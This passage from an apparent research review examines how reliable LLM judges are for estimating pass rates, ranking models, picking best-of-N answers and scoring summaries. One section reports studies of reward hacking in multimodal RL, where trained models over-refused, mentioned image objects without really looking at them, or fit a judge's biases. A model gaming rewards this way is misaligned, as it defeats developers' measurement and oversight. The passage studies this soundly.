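however many verdicts the judge gives. They then show that ρ² is at most one half when the judge agrees with the human marks at least 50% of the time, but no more often than the model under test is right. The factor is then at most 2, so the judge can save no more than half of the labels.

A good model makes few mistakes, and a weaker judge's own errors obscure them. Suppose a model gets 90 of 100 answers right and the judge marks 90 of the 100 correctly. At best, the judge rejects all 10 wrong answers and 10 correct ones. Only half of the answers it rejects are then wrong, ρ² is 0.44, and the efficiency factor is at most 1.8.

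Some judges with high agreement provide no help. If humans accept 90% of answers, a judge that accepts 90% at random would agree with the human labels 82% of the time and, on average, report the right pass rate. But its verdicts would give no information about which answers were right, and the developer couldn't know that its pass rate was accurate without enough human labels to measure the rate directly.

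The theorem applies to right-or-wrong marks, a random sample of labelled answers and methods that give the right result on average. Its limit of 2 does not hold when the judge is more accurate than the model it assesses, which can happen on tasks where checking an answer is much easier than producing one. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the model, the limit rises to 4.

In experiments on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the possible saving exceeded a factor of two only when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. On MT-Bench, with GPT-4 as the judge, the factor came close to two for some models but never reached it. Replacing right-or-wrong marks with the judge's probabilities increased the saving somewhat, but the factor stayed below two when Llama 3.1 405B judged the stronger Claude 3.5. The tests used only text and models from 2024 or earlier, but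 the theorem does not depend on the model or on whether the input contains images.

Many judges will not come close to a factor of two. When the model is right half the time, the average JUPE judge grades about 60% of answers correctly. That makes it more accurate than the model, so the limit of two doesn't apply, but its efficiency factor is still only about 1.04.

Dorner and colleagues show that a judge's errors may not cancel out, even when a developer only wants to know which of two models is better. A judge with 85% agreement can overstate one model's score by 15 points and understate the other's by 15, so the ranking is certain only if the true scores differ by more than 30 points. A weak judge can reverse the ranking. For example, if the judge's answers serve as the answer key, the better model loses a point whenever it correctly answers a question that the judge gets wrong.

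### When a person accepts more than one rating

These corrections all treat the human label as correct. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) considers cases in which the same person would accept several ratings. For example, whether a comment is toxic may depend on how the rater interprets the instructions. Most studies use forced choice, where each rater must pick one rating. The alternative is a response set, where raters mark every rating they find reasonable.

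Forced choice can make very different opinions look the same. Suppose ten people rate two comments. Five are sure the first is toxic, and the other five are sure it is not. All ten think the second could reasonably count as either, and when they have to choose, they split five to five. The forced choices are identical, but a moderator who wants to remove anything that most people think could reasonably count as toxic should remove the second comment and keep the first.

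Guerdan and colleagues prove that forced choices reveal the underlying response sets only if the task has an option for every combination of reasonable ratings. A yes-or-no question therefore needs a third option, which raters are told to pick when both answers are reasonable. When raters compare two responses, a clearly defined tie can serve as this third option.

On one toxicity task, Mistral Small ranked first of eight judges when scored against response sets but seventh when scored against forced choices. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first under forced choice, although its filtering decisions were 30% less consistent with people's than those of Mistral Small. The final version of *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, which covers 11 text-only tasks and nine commercial models, reports that forced choice can lead developers to pick a judge that performs up to 31% worse.

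That figure shows how bad the problem could be, not how bad it usually is. The researchers had response sets from the judges but only forced choices from people, so they simulated the missing human response sets. They assumed a probability that someone who picked the negative rating also found the positive one reasonable, and varied it over the range seen in the judges. On one task, rating the fluency of summaries, that range was 0.1 to 0.53.

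Collecting some real response sets is feasible. In the simulations, having both kinds of rating for 100 items worked almost as well as having response sets for every item. Multimodal benchmarks could include both kinds for a sample of questions such as which of two captions is better. Multi-Crit's separate criteria remove some of the ambiguity, because raters no longer have to weigh completeness against factuality, but a rater may still find two captions equally expressive.

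### Good agreement, poor choices

Guerdan and colleagues test judges on filtering and on estimating how common a property is, and the best judge for one use may not be the best for the other. Picking the best of several answers is a third use. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had GPT-5 score four answers to each of 5,000 text prompts from 0 to 100. GPT-5's scores correlated at 0.47 with the reference scores, which many developers would consider acceptable. But choosing the answer with the highest score achieved only 21.0% of the improvement over random choice that perfect choice would have achieved. GPT-5 picked the best answer 31.6% of the time, compared with about 25% for guessing.

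The overall correlation of 0.47 is misleading because some prompts get better answers than others. A judge that gave 90 to every answer to an easy prompt and 40 to every answer to a hard one could correlate well with the reference scores, but it couldn't help choose between answers to the same prompt. When Landesberg removed the differences between prompts, the correlation fell to 0.27. Those differences made up 74% of the variance in GPT-5's scores and 81% in the reference scores. By these figures, only about 0.06 of the 0.47 comes from telling apart answers to the same prompt.

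Ties were another problem, as GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores and gave two answers to the same prompt the same score in 67% of comparisons. When it compared 7,000 pairs directly instead of scoring each answer separately, ties fell from 59.8% to 3.9%, and the share of the possible improvement it achieved rose from 21.1% to 61.2%. The gain would probably be smaller for harder choices, because this test involved choosing between only two answers, and 500 of the pairs included a deliberately unhelpful answer that was easy to reject. Landesberg found that direct comparison did not always help when choosing among four answers.

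The reference scores came with the dataset, and Landesberg did not check them against new human ratings. Errors in those scores could make GPT-5 look worse at choosing than it is, but they would not explain why direct comparison did so much better on the same pairs.

Li et al. and Hu et al. found that multimodal judges with higher benchmark scores also picked better answers. This is consistent with Landesberg's result, because their benchmarks consist of response pairs, so a judge can score well only by telling apart answers to the same question. Landesberg's objection applies more to the correlations that other studies report for judges scoring single answers, because those correlations can reflect differences between questions. A developer who plans to use a judge for best-of-N selection should measure how much better its choices are than random ones.

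### When the model learns from the judge

Training a model with a judge's rewards changes how the model writes, so the judge's error rates measured before training may not hold for the new answers. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model learns to earn high rewards without doing the task better.

*Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3-VL models with 2 to 32 billion parameters on questions about images, some of which the models should refuse for safety reasons. The simplest reward checked only the form of the output and strongly favoured refusing. As training raised the 2B model's reward, the quality of its answers fell by an average of 0.98 points on a ten-point scale, and 42.6% of its answers counted as hacking. At 32B, 18.3% of answers counted as hacking, but more than half were still worse than before training.

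Yao and colleagues also looked separately at the answers whose reward had risen. In several experiments, with both small and large models, hacking was more common among these answers than among all answers. Training was therefore rewarding new failures, so the hacking was not just left over from the original model.

Checking for keywords from a reference answer reduced the 2B model's hacking rate from 42.6% to 25.5%. Adding a second keyword check, meant to reward evidence from the image, raised it to 27.7% and also raised the rate for the three larger models. A model could satisfy this check by mentioning objects without looking at them properly.

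These rewards were fixed rules, so the results are only indirect evidence about judges. In one experiment, though, a vision-language judge supplied part of the reward by checking whether answers to chart questions used the image correctly. Hacking fell from 10.0% to 8.5%. The researchers conclude that checking visual evidence helps when the checker is reliable. But they compare a judge on chart questions with keywords on safety questions, so the task could explain some of the difference.

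A more serious problem with the chart result is that the model that checked the image during training, Qwen3-VL-235B, also decided which answers counted as hacking. If training taught the smaller model to fit this judge's particular biases, the measured hacking rate would fall whether or not the answers improved. Human labels on the trained model's answers would show whether they did. Developers who use a judge as a reward need such labels at intervals during training, because labels collected before training describe answers the model may no longer give.

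### How uncertain is one verdict?

Even when the average score is accurate, a developer can be unsure about any particular score. In *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, Gupta and Kumar (2026) try to measure this uncertainty with conformal prediction, which turns a single score into a set of plausible ones. They tested four text-only judges on eight summaries of each of 30 documents.

Suppose people have scored 99 summaries from 1 to 5, and a developer wants a set of likely scores for each new summary that contains the human score at least 90% of the time. The developer sorts the 99 gaps between the judge's scores and people's and takes the 90th smallest. If that gap is 1, a new summary that the judge scores 3 gets the set {2, 3, 4}. The 90% guarantee holds whatever kinds of mistakes the judge makes, provided the new summaries come from the same source as the old ones.

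The guarantee holds on average across summaries, not for each one. If 80% of the summaries are easy and 20% are hard, the sets could contain the human score for 98% of the easy ones but only 58% of the hard ones and still reach 90% overall.

The sets were often too wide to be useful. For fluency and factual consistency, they contained between 4.5 and 5 of the five possible scores on average. A set with all five scores always contains the right one, so it gives the developer no information. The sets for relevance were narrower, with about three scores.

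Gupta and Kumar recommend using the width of the set to decide which summaries people should check. Across all judges and criteria, width correlated with the judge's error at 0.576, but within a single criterion the correlation was only −0.01 to 0.34. Width therefore mostly reflects that judges are worse at some criteria than others, and is much less useful for identifying which summaries are hard to judge.

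For a given judge and criterion, the width of a set depends only on the score, because the same gap applies to every summary. With a gap of 1, a score of 3 always gives three possible scores, {2, 3, 4}, and a score of 5 always gives two, {4, 5}, because the scale ends at 5. Two summaries with the same score therefore get sets of the same width, even if one is much harder to judge. The researchers found that different judges tended to give wide sets to the same documents, and they take this as a sign that width measures difficulty. But it could also mean that the judges gave those documents similar scores.

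Their other check is for contradictions between a judge's verdicts. If a judge prefers summary A to B, B to C and C to A, at least one of the three verdicts must be wrong, assuming the summaries have a true order. Finding these cycles requires no human labels. For coherence, 0.8% to 4.1% of groups of three summaries formed a cycle, depending on the judge, but 33% to 50% of documents had at least one cycle.

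Gupta and Kumar argue that the low averages hide widespread inconsistency. Part of the gap between the average rate and the share of documents with cycles arises because eight summaries make 56 groups of three. If cycles occurred independently at a rate of 0.8%, about 36% of documents would have at least one. Llama 3.1 70B had that rate, and 33% of its documents had cycles. Mistral Small's cycles were more concentrated. At its rate of 4.1%, independent cycles would appear in about 90% of documents, but only half had any, and in the worst document 17 of the 56 groups formed one.

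A document with 17 cycles is a good candidate for human review, but a ranking may still be wrong when there are no cycles. For example, a judge that always preferred the longer summary would produce none.
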